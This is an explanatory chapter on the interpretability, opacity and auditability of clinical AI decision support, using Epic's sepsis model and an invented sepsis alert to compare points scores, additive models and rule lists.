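# Interpretability and auditability of clinical AI decision support systems

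## Clinical decision support systems and where they are opaque

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice, a risk estimate or an alert about a particular patient, which the clinician is free to ignore. Hospitals have had such software since the 1970s. Much of it is simple, such as prescribing systems that warn a doctor when two drugs interact badly, or reminders that a blood test is overdue. Newer systems estimate which patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, or propose a diagnosis from a written case history.

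The calculation between input and output has changed most. A pharmacist can look up the entry that triggered a drug warning, but many newer systems use an opaque model, which means a competent person cannot follow how it gets from input to output by inspecting it. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good example because hospitals have tried almost every kind of software on it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other conditions.

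### From the patient record to the bedside

Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. By the company's own count, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it as of August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

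The software computes the model's inputs from the patient's record, which holds vital signs, laboratory values, orders and notes. Epic's sepsis model has 66 inputs, which the developers derived from 900 candidate variables, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). Every 15 minutes the model turns these inputs into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment. The clinician then examines the patient, orders tests, starts antibiotics or dismisses the alert.

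The threshold comes near the end of the chain and determines which scores trigger an alert. Epic recommended 25 as a starting point for evaluation. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan's threshold but not at Emory's.

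A clinician who sees no alert also cannot tell why from its absence alone. The score may be low, or the hospital may be muting further alerts for some hours after an earlier one, as many do. The record may also still contain too little data for a reliable score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, and at Michigan 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour.

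Clinical decision support helps patients only when someone acts on it. In a Thai hospital trial covered by the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The improvement was real but modest, and it depended on the staff as much as on the model. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to tie a model's output to a defined user, decision and action rather than judge the model as an isolated classifier.

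### An invented sepsis alert

Real sepsis models are too large to work through on paper, so the running example from here on is an invented model with invented numbers. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and issues an alert when that risk reaches 30%. The estimate depends on two findings: low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

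| Lactate | Blood pressure | Estimated risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5% | No |
| High | Normal | 15% | No |
| Normal | Low | 10% | No |
| High | Low | 40% | Yes |

High lactate alone adds 10 percentage points to the baseline risk, and low blood pressure alone adds 5. If the two effects were additive, a patient with both would have a risk of 20%, which would not trigger an alert. The model instead estimates 40%, and the extra 20 points come from the combination of the two findings.

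The table does not show what kind of model produced it. These risks could come from a four-line card or from a neural network with a million parameters.

### Five kinds of system

The oldest kind of clinical decision support system, familiar from early expert systems, uses hand-written rules. People write if-then statements and the computer applies them. *Clinical Value of Galectin-9, Soluble TREM-1, and Soluble CD25 Among Critically Ill Patients*, a study from Korea University Ansan Hospital, describes an emergency department that uses such a rule. A triage nurse enters vital signs and mental status, and the patient gets one point each for altered mental status, fast breathing and low blood pressure. This score is called qSOFA. If it is two or more, the ordering system shows the patient's name in violet. Such rules are crude, but they can help patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic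 sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) summarises a trial in five Saudi hospitals that found lower 90-day in-hospital mortality with qSOFA-based electronic screening than with no screening.

A risk score assigns points to several measurements and adds them up. Risk scores can overlap with rules. qSOFA, for example, is a very small risk score combined with a rule for what happens when the total reaches two. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) uses vital signs, level of consciousness and whether the patient is on extra oxygen. According to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, clinicians widely use NEWS in the United Kingdom, and it can predict death, intensive care admission and cardiac arrest within 24 hours.

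In machine learning, an algorithm rather than a person sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculation, by fitting them to the records of past patients. Epic's second sepsis model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The algorithm builds a small tree, checks where its predictions go wrong, builds another tree to correct those errors, and repeats this many times. The sum of the trees' numbers determines the score.

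Language models accept free text, which the systems above mostly cannot use. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis in primary care* describes a language-model system that takes a written account of a patient with a headache and picks which of seven specialist modules should assess the case, such as those for sudden "thunderclap" headache and for inflamed arteries at the temple. It also outputs a reason of at most 30 words and supporting quotations from the patient's note. The reason is generated text too, and its format does not guarantee that it matches the computation behind the choice.

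An agent also selects its own inputs. Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts from the patient's initial complaint, forms possible diagnoses, and then chooses questions and tests one after another, taking cost into account. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors* reports that, in simulations, it correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult published cases, against 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, against 46.8%. A test order can be a function call, a structured request that returns a result as text. The agent in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* obtains laboratory values, radiology reports and microbiology results this way, and adds each result to the material for its next step. Such agents can log every step, but someone following the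 log can't take the inputs as given, because each one depends on earlier outputs.

Actual products mix these kinds. In Epic's system, for example, a machine-learning model produces the score, and a simple threshold rule turns it into an alert.

### Measuring how well an alert works

Four measures come up often. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and outcomes. If the invented model is well calibrated, about 40 of every 100 patients it gives a 40%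 risk will develop sepsis. Because only those patients set off its alert, its positive predictive value would also be 40%, and 60% of its alerts would be false.

Real sepsis alerts do considerably worse than that. Tuttle and colleagues studied Epic's second model in three Massachusetts hospitals while its scores were hidden from clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 650 of those cases, a sensitivity of 62%. It also flagged 12.4% of the hospitalisations without sepsis, producing roughly 3,800 false alarms. The positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. This is consistent with the model's respectable AUROC of 0.86, because positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare the condition is and AUROC does not.

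The AUROC depends on which scores are counted. To get the figure of 0.86, Tuttle and colleagues used one score per hospitalisation, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else. Choosing scores this way requires knowing who developed sepsis, which no clinician knows at the time. When they instead took the highest score of the past two hours, hour by hour, and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight, the average AUROC fell to 0.62. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, from 0.82–0.92 per hospital encounter to 0.75–0.86 per prediction with a four-hour horizon. Part of the gap may be because their four health systems had all tuned the model to local patients beforehand and the Massachusetts hospitals had not, though the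 two teams' methods also differ.

Developers' own performance figures are not always reliable. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports 0.65 across more than 900,000 cases. For the second model, Epic's reported AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 falls within the range that Wong and colleagues measured.

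Anyone with the scores and the outcomes can calculate all four measures without opening the model at all.

### Secrecy, training and complexity

People call a model a "black box" for largely unrelated reasons. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters, search engines and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by machine-learning algorithms themselves and the scale at which they operate. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) gives much the same list for medicine.

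Epic's two sepsis models show why the separation is useful. Both are proprietary. The first was a penalised logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and uses a standard formula to convert it into a probability. A statistician could follow the model if given the list of weights, so the obstacle for statisticians is secrecy, which disclosure would remove. A surgeon who has never worked with logistic regression would understand little more after seeing the same list. This second obstacle depends on the reader, and teaching or a better presentation can remove it.

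The second model would remain opaque even if Epic published every tree and every clinician took a course in statistics. Each tree is easy to read, but the score combines all of them, over 66 inputs, and a given laboratory value can raise the score in one tree and lower it in another depending on what else is in the record. Nobody could trace how the whole model reaches a score, and this is opacity from complexity. For most clinicians the second model is opaque in all three ways, so a hospital that obtains the full specification from the vendor has dealt with only one of them.

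The hypothetical alert could also be opaque in any of these ways. The vendor might keep the four-line card secret, the card might use mathematical notation that the reader isn't trained to understand, or the four risks might come from a million-parameter network that is too complex to follow.

### Training opacity and inference opacity

Hatherley and colleagues adopt the computer scientist Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, an input leads to a particular output. It has training opacity when they cannot say how, in general, the training data produced its parameters.

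Suppose a model gives a patient with high lactate and low blood pressure a score of 40%. A clinician could ask why this patient gets 40%, which is a question about inference, or what in past patients' records led the model to give this combination 40% rather than 20%, which is a question about training. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

Inference opacity and training opacity also have different causes. Hatherley and colleagues attribute inference opacity to size, since nobody can follow a model by looking at it if it has more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory. Training opacity comes from how the parameters were set. A neural network usually starts with random parameters. The learning algorithm takes a small batch of patient records, measures the model's error on them, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and moves on to the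 next batch. Each adjustment depends on the earlier ones, so training on the same records in a different order can produce a different model.

A model can have one kind of opacity without the other. If a network has only two parameters but learned them from 100,000 patients in shuffled batches, anyone can follow its calculation, but nobody can reconstruct by inspection how those patients' data led to each parameter's final value. Another model might multiply together a million simple frequencies counted from past records, such as how often patients with sepsis had a high lactate. Anyone with the records can recompute any single frequency, but nobody can take in all million and explain why the model gave a patient a probability of 40%.

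Large clinical models are generally opaque in both ways, and local adaptation makes it harder to explain how the data produced the parameters. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted Epic's model to their own historical patients before switching it on, so the explanation differs at each. For a language model, the explanation must also cover the enormous body of text the developer used to train the model before any hospital adapted it. The hospital has usually never seen that text.

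## What interpretability means and whether medicine needs it

People who object to opaque models ask for interpretability, explainability or transparency, and many use the three words interchangeably. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. The vocabulary is still unsettled. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, had to search for seven variants, from "explainable" to "illustratable", to find the medical papers on a single question.

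The differences matter because a system can have one of these properties and lack another.

| Property | Meaning | A sepsis alert that has it but lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can read and follow the model's own calculation | The vendor's staff can follow the four-line card, but the vendor keeps it secret, so it is not transparent |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see the model, its data and its test results | The vendor publishes a million parameters that nobody can follow, so the model is not interpretable |
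| Explainability | Someone can give an account of why an output came about | Separate software names high lactate as the main reason for a network's 40%, but the network itself is not interpretable |
| Auditability | An independent person can reconstruct and test how a recommendation came about | The hospital stores every input and the exact version of a network, so an auditor can re-run it without being able to interpret it |
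| Justification | There is good reason to accept the output | Trials show that an alert saves lives, though nobody can explain its scores |

A readable model can also fail an audit. If a hospital uses the four-line card but keeps only the latest lactate value, nobody can later determine which line applied when the alert appeared.

Explanation and justification are easy to confuse. An explanation describes how a judgment came about, whereas a justification gives reasons why it is a good one (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The association was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. "The risk is low because the patient has asthma" would accurately explain the model's output, but it would be a bad reason to treat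 the patient less urgently.

A good justification for a decision may not be the real reason for it. Hatherley and colleagues, in their 2026 defence of post hoc explanations, imagine a manager who rejects a proposal by citing a genuine shortage of money, but is really worried about how the proposal would affect their own role. The shortage is a sound reason, but more money would not change the decision. Software that attaches a sound medical reason to a score creates the same problem if the model never used that reason. The clinician will then expect the score to change when the reason no longer applies, but it may not.

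### Simulating a model, understanding its parts and understanding its training

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a person might understand how a model works. Simulatability means that a person can take the model's inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the learning algorithm. For example, mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a single solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

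The terms are still in use, but the meaning of the last, algorithmic transparency, has changed. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure that produces an output, such as finding the most similar past case and copying its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise uses it for an open mathematical path from input to output. A vendor who advertises "algorithmic transparency" may therefore be promising transparency only about how the system makes predictions, not about how it was trained.

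Decomposability can make a model seem easier to interpret than it is. A linear model gives each input its own weight, but that weight makes sense only alongside the other inputs. In Lipton's example of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because the people most likely to get the vaccine are also the people most at risk.

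Lipton also argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of inputs or a very deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### A tree with 200 branches and a formula without meanings

Suppose a sepsis model is a decision tree of yes-or-no questions with 200 branches, each a different route from the first question to a final risk. The tree contains 199 questions, but if it is well balanced, no patient passes through more than eight of them, because eight yes-or-no answers can separate 256 groups. A nurse could trace one patient's route in a minute or two.

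Nobody could hold the whole tree in mind, though. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about very large collections of simple rules. Lipton noted that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the routes through it. He suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed to reach a single prediction, and the 200-branch tree has only the second.

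This determines which questions people can answer by reading the tree. A doctor who asks why a patient got 40% can read up to eight answers, which are exactly what the model computed. A safety committee that asks whether a higher lactate ever lowers the risk must compare branches throughout the tree, and will want a computer to do it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, but this tree would meet a limit of eight levels. A limit of four levels allows at most 16 branches.

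A short formula can fail in the opposite way. The following one reproduces the invented sepsis model exactly:

risk (%) = 5 + 10*a* + 5*b* + 20*ab*

Here *a* is 1 if lactate is high, *b* is 1 if blood pressure is low, and each is 0 if the measurement is normal. A patient with both findings has a risk of 5 + 10 + 5 + 20 = 40%. If *a* and *b* came from another program and nobody knew what they measured, the formula would still be simulatable, because anyone could do the sum, but it would not be decomposable, because a clinician could not check whether *a* = 1 is true of the patient or whether it makes medical sense to add 20 points when *a* and *b* are both 1.

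*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the senses of interpretability as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable. That holds only if simulating a model includes reasoning about what its variables stand for. It seems better to keep the two senses separate, because a formula involves the same arithmetic whether or not its variables are labelled, but only the labelled version is useful at the bedside.

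### Guidotti's four problems

Lipton's senses describe what a person might understand. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, instead sorted the research by the task it tries to solve, and arrived at four:

- **Model explanation** means building a readable model that imitates the opaque one across all its cases.
- **Outcome explanation** means giving the reasons for a single output, such as one patient's 40%.
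- **Model inspection** means showing some property of the opaque model in a picture or in text, for instance how the risk changes as lactate rises.
- **Transparent box design** means training a readable model on the original data, with no opaque model to explain.

A method that works for one task may not help with another. For example, a graph of risk against lactate, averaged over thousands of patients, does not show a doctor why a particular patient triggered an alert.

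Guidotti and colleagues judge an imitation by its fidelity, which they calculate like accuracy, except that they compare the imitation with the opaque model's outputs instead of with what happened to the patients. High fidelity can mean very little. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure, so the invented model issues 10 alerts. A rule that never issues an alert would have 90% fidelity because it agrees with the model on the other 90 patients, even though it misses all 10 alerts.

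### What each person needs to know

How much understanding is enough depends on the user and how much time they have. Guidotti and colleagues list time and expertise among the factors that determine whether a model is interpretable, but in 2018 they found no work that had tested how long people need to understand an explanation.

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes knowing how a system reaches conclusions in general from knowing which features mattered for one prediction. Doctors have general knowledge of a laboratory test because they know the chemistry behind it, but they cannot explain why an individual result came out as it did. Amann and colleagues think general knowledge is enough for some uses of decision support, but they want the reasons behind each prediction for riskier uses.

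Because patients have to consent to treatment, Amann and colleagues think a doctor should at least be able to tell them what the system takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples. They also want patients to be able to find out what goal a system was designed to meet, since a model built to maximise survival may give poor advice to someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that explanations of individual outputs help patients, who would have to interpret charts and statistics while ill. Grote would rather patients learn how the system works and performs from their doctor or the consent form.

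A hospital needs to know whether the system will work on its own patients and equipment. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but failed elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive care patients. An explanation method could have warned the developers, but a buyer could have discovered the failure through a trial run, without any explanation. Hospitals must also decide whether to trust the supplier. Hatherley and colleagues recommend what other writers call institutional explanations, which cover the design decisions, the efforts to avoid bias and the involvement of intended users.

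A regulator needs evidence that the product does what its maker claims for the intended patients. In the United States, the regulator also has to consider whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

### The argument against acting on opaque advice

Some writers hold that clinicians should not act on advice from an opaque model at all. The argument runs as follows:

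1. A clinician may act on advice only with good reason to think it is right for the patient.
2. Having good reason requires understanding how the advice came about.
3. Nobody can understand how an opaque model arrived at its advice.
4. Therefore a clinician may not act on an opaque model's advice.

Most of the dispute is about whether clinicians must understand a model to have good reason to rely on it. Few people doubt that they need good reason. An opaque model is by definition one that nobody can follow, although supporters of post hoc explanation think a partial understanding is possible and sufficient.

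Hatherley and colleagues take three arguments for that requirement from the philosopher Maya Krishnan, a critic of the demand for interpretability. According to these arguments, clinicians who cannot understand the reasoning behind a recommendation are not justified in accepting it (the justification problem), cannot detect bias or spurious reasoning in it (the antidiscrimination problem), and cannot rationally settle a disagreement with it (the reconciliation problem).

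The justification problem assumes the disputed premise that only understanding can justify a belief. It needs an argument for that premise, and everyday practice suggests that other things can justify beliefs too. A doctor who treats a high lactate result relies on the laboratory's track record without being able to explain that particular number.

Discrimination is a real danger, but reading the model is neither the only way to detect it nor always a good one. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used in the 1970s and 1980s to screen applicants. The program made no reference to ethnicity, but it discriminated against ethnic minorities by inferring ethnicity from surnames and places of birth. Checking the list of inputs for ethnicity would not have revealed the discrimination, but comparing interview rates between groups could have.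 Understanding the model helps more with the next step, finding the source of the bias and removing it.

The reconciliation problem is harder to dismiss. Suppose the invented model gives a patient a 40% chance of sepsis, but the doctor believes the patient does not have it. The doctor knows that the patient has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate, and always has low blood pressure. If the alert lists high lactate and low blood pressure as its inputs, the doctor can see that the model did not account for either fact and can reasonably discount the alert. If the alert shows only the number, the doctor cannot tell whether the model has already allowed for the seizure. A good track record does not help, because it describes the average patient with that score.

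However, the doctor needs much less than a readable model here. A list of the inputs and their values would meet most of that need. Amann and colleagues give disagreement as a main reason for wanting explainability, but add that explanations will help much more with systematic errors, such as those from biased data, than with random ones.

### Reliability in place of understanding

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that doctors can have good reason to use a treatment without understanding how it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. These prescriptions are justified by evidence that the drugs help. Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on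 the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

London concludes that hospitals should judge models as they judge other medical interventions, preferably by randomised trials. Philosophers call this position reliabilism, because the justification comes from a process being reliable, not from understanding how it works. London also thinks that a preference for understandable models can kill patients, because the simpler model may be less accurate. Without some benefit to offset that risk, he considers a blanket preference for simplicity "a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote.

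This could happen with the invented alert. A hospital that insisted on a purely additive score would never issue an alert for patients with both findings, although 40 of every 100 such patients would develop sepsis. But the four-line card is just as easy to read and gives the correct number, so the error would come from choosing the wrong simple model. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, and she denies that interpretability generally reduces accuracy. Where she is right, London's objection fails because the hospital loses no accuracy by using an interpretable model.

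Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma base their version of reliabilism on work about computer simulations. By Grote's account, they name four things that can justify a clinician's belief in a model:

- verification and validation, which check that the software works as intended and that its results match reality
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when conditions change
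- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

Grote thinks these are the right topics but finds them too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma do not say how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor would count as reliable.

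Reliabilism may even lead to a duty to follow AI models. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that if models come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with the models'. Bjerring and Busch see a difficulty in this, because the doctor would be deferring to a system whose workings nobody can meaningfully explain to the patient.

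### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote's main objection to London is that results for drugs apply more reliably in new settings than results for models. If a drug trial includes the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect elsewhere, but a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital has different cameras, patients or ways of labelling data. In Thailand, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many images because of poor lighting, although it had outperformed specialists during its development.

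Sepsis models support this point. Epic's first model did worse in outside evaluations than in the company's own, and the second needed very different thresholds at different health systems. But researchers discovered both facts by comparing scores with outcomes, without needing an explanation of the scores. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar reply to Grote. They regard poor generalisation as a fault of the algorithm and its training data that open development practices can reveal, and they point out that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Grote's objection is a good reason to retest a model at each hospital but a weaker reason to require that it be interpretable, and Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

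Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a more accurate model does not necessarily do more good. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, particularly when they find it opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand and use might therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore.

This argument is strong against choosing a model by its AUROC. It is much weaker against London's proposal, because a randomised trial that counts deaths already includes patients whose doctors ignored the alert. The Saudi trial of electronic qSOFA screening provides such evidence for sepsis, but it tested a rule that anyone can read, so it doesn't support opaque models in particular.

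Some decisions raise a question of fairness that no trial can settle. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, discuss the allocation of donated livers. They agree with London that accuracy matters for getting the most benefit from scarce organs, but they argue that a fair procedure must also be accountable and open to checks for bias, and that an inexplicable ranking is neither. A patient who loses a place on the list has a claim to know why, even if the ranking saves more lives overall. The argument applies to a sepsis score if a hospital uses it to decide who gets the last intensive care bed, but has little bearing on an alert that prompts a doctor to examine one more patient.

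### Explainability as a duty and interpretability by design

Amann and colleagues make a broader ethical case based on four principles of medical ethics. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, and a patient can hardly consent to a process the doctor cannot describe. The duty to do good requires doctors to adapt advice to the individual, and the duty to avoid harm requires them to catch misclassifications. Justice requires that someone be able to find and correct discrimination. They conclude that leaving explainability out of clinical decision support threatens all four principles.

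Amann and colleagues qualify their conclusion. In discussing the law, they allow that performance alone can be sufficient where explainability is not possible. They base the ethical duty to reduce opacity on recent progress in identifying the main features behind a model's output. The case for explainability therefore depends largely on how good the available explanations are, and they expect methods that approximate an opaque model to be less accurate than inherently explainable models. The duties to do good and avoid harm support explainability only if explanations help doctors catch mistakes, which needs to be tested in experiments.

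Grote prefers to build interpretability into the model and distinguishes two ways of doing so. The strong version uses simple models such as regressions and small decision trees. The moderate version combines a deep network with parts that a person can interpret. Grote defends the moderate version and doubts that the strong one can compete on medical images, where deep learning has produced the major advances.

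Alina Barnett and colleagues developed a model that judges whether a breast lesion on a mammogram is malignant. Expert radiologists marked the edges of lesions in a set of training images, and the developers penalised the model during training for using irrelevant parts of the picture. On a new image, the model highlights the regions it relies on and compares them with typical lesion edges from its training. A radiologist can look at the two side by side and disagree with the comparison. The model's AUROC was roughly 0.84, compared with 0.91 for the radiologists in the study.

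Grote acknowledges that the design has not been shown to reduce diagnostic errors, and that it is unclear how the model compares with an unrestricted deep network, so the effect of interpretability on its performance is unknown. Grote also concedes that the line between an explanation built into the last layers of a network and one added on top is blurry. The method needs diagnostic criteria that experts already agree on. The case for simple models looks better for sepsis than for mammograms, since Rudin's claim about accuracy is most plausible for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as blood pressure and lactate.

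Scholars disagree about whether clinical AI has to be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen examined 34 papers on the question, published over six years in 25 journals, and found neither a consensus nor a trend. Scholars also disagree about whether the law gives people a right to explanation or only recommends it. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against autonomous opaque systems compelling, but they do not extend it to every opaque tool. In discussing informed consent, they compare opaque tools with idiopathic diagnoses, in which a doctor identifies a condition without knowing its cause.

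Their main criticism is that many arguments for explainability treat advice from an opaque model as if it were an automated decision, or as if the clinician had no other evidence. A doctor who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient, order tests and use the findings to justify prescribing antibiotics. This defence of opaque models works only if doctors do those things. Grote cites research in which junior clinicians deferred to a model's output, and if a doctor prescribes antibiotics simply because an alert appeared, the decision is in effect automated.

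## Scores, additive models and rules that a person can read

A hospital that follows Rudin's advice to build an interpretable model still has to choose which kind. For tabular data, the usual candidates are points scores, generalized additive models and rule lists. All of them can reproduce the invented sepsis alert, and each is easy to misread in a different way.

### Points scores

A points score, such as qSOFA, adds up points for a patient's findings, and a lookup table often converts the total into a risk. In one version of the invented alert, high lactate is worth 2 points and low blood pressure 1 point.

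| Total points | Findings | Estimated risk | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither | 5% | No |
| 1 | Low blood pressure only | 10% | No |
| 2 | High lactate only | 15% | No |
| 3 | Both | 40% | Yes |

Suppose a patient arrives with low blood pressure and a normal lactate. The score is 1, the risk is 10% and no alert appears. Three hours later, a second lactate test comes back high. This adds 2 points, which raises the score to 3 and the risk to 40%. The alert appears because the risk is now above the 30% threshold. A nurse can check the sum without a computer and see that the new lactate result triggered the alert.

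Each additional point need not raise the risk by the same amount. Going from 0 points to 1 raises it by 5 percentage points, while going from 2 to 3 raises it by 25. The lookup table can capture the effect of the combination only because every combination has its own total. If the developers also gave 1 point for fast breathing, a patient with fast breathing and low blood pressure would have 2 points, and so would a patient whose only finding was high lactate. The score would have to give both patients the same risk, even if one was much sicker.

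*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) describes GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that learns the points in a risk score from intensive care records. The resulting scores predicted death better than established severity scores and used at most 82 parameters.

### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model uses curves in place of points. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, write it as

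*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

In a model of deaths from pneumonia, *y* is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value E[*y*] is the probability of death. Each *x* is an input, such as age or temperature, and each *f* is a curve that turns that input into a contribution to the risk. β₀ is a starting value that is the same for everyone. The link function *g* converts the probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Contributions can be added on this scale without the probability going below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

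To read a curve, a doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads off the height. The developers shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so a positive height raises the risk and a negative one lowers it. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. If the starting value is −2.2, a risk of 10%, being 86 raises the total to −1.85, or 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which brings the total to at least −0.85 and the risk to at least 30%.

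A plain additive model cannot reproduce the invented alert. In log odds, the baseline risk of 5% is −2.94, high lactate adds 1.21 and low blood pressure adds 0.75. The sum is −0.98, which is a risk of 27%, so a patient whose true risk is 40% would not trigger an alert. A training algorithm would adjust both contributions to get closer to 40%, but this would make the other estimates worse.

Caruana and colleagues deal with this by adding terms for pairs of inputs, and call the result a GA²M. The algorithm first fits the single curves, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs and 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model uses ten. A reader sees each pair as a heat map. One shows that the youngest patients have the highest risk among those with cancer, whereas risk rises with age among other patients. For the sepsis alert, a pair term of 0.58 for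 high lactate with low blood pressure brings the estimate to 40%.

The explainable boosting machine, a widely used model of this type, learns its curves from boosted trees (*FlagGAM*, 2026). Epic's second sepsis model also consists of boosted trees, but an additive model limits each tree to one input or one pair of inputs, so all the trees for lactate add up to a single curve that fits on a page.

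### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The computer starts at the top and stops at the first one that fits the patient. The invented alert needs four:

1. If lactate is high and blood pressure is low, the risk is 40%.
2. Otherwise, if lactate is high, the risk is 15%.
3. Otherwise, if blood pressure is low, the risk is 10%.
4. Otherwise, the risk is 5%.

Clinicians can write readable rules, an algorithm can learn them from data, or a language model can draft them, as in *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026). *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) shows part of a rule list for stroke risk. A patient who fits no earlier rule but has a cerebrovascular disorder gets a risk of 47.8%, and a patient who fits none of the rules gets 8.7%.

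The third rule's 10% risk applies to patients with low blood pressure only if their lactate is normal, but people easily forget the "otherwise" that sets this condition. The order of the rules matters just as much. If someone moved the second rule to the top, every patient with both findings would get 15% and the alert would never appear, although each rule would still look reasonable.

### Asthma and pneumonia

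Lipton's asthma example comes from a large mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues describe. Its researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate program that learned rules produced the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

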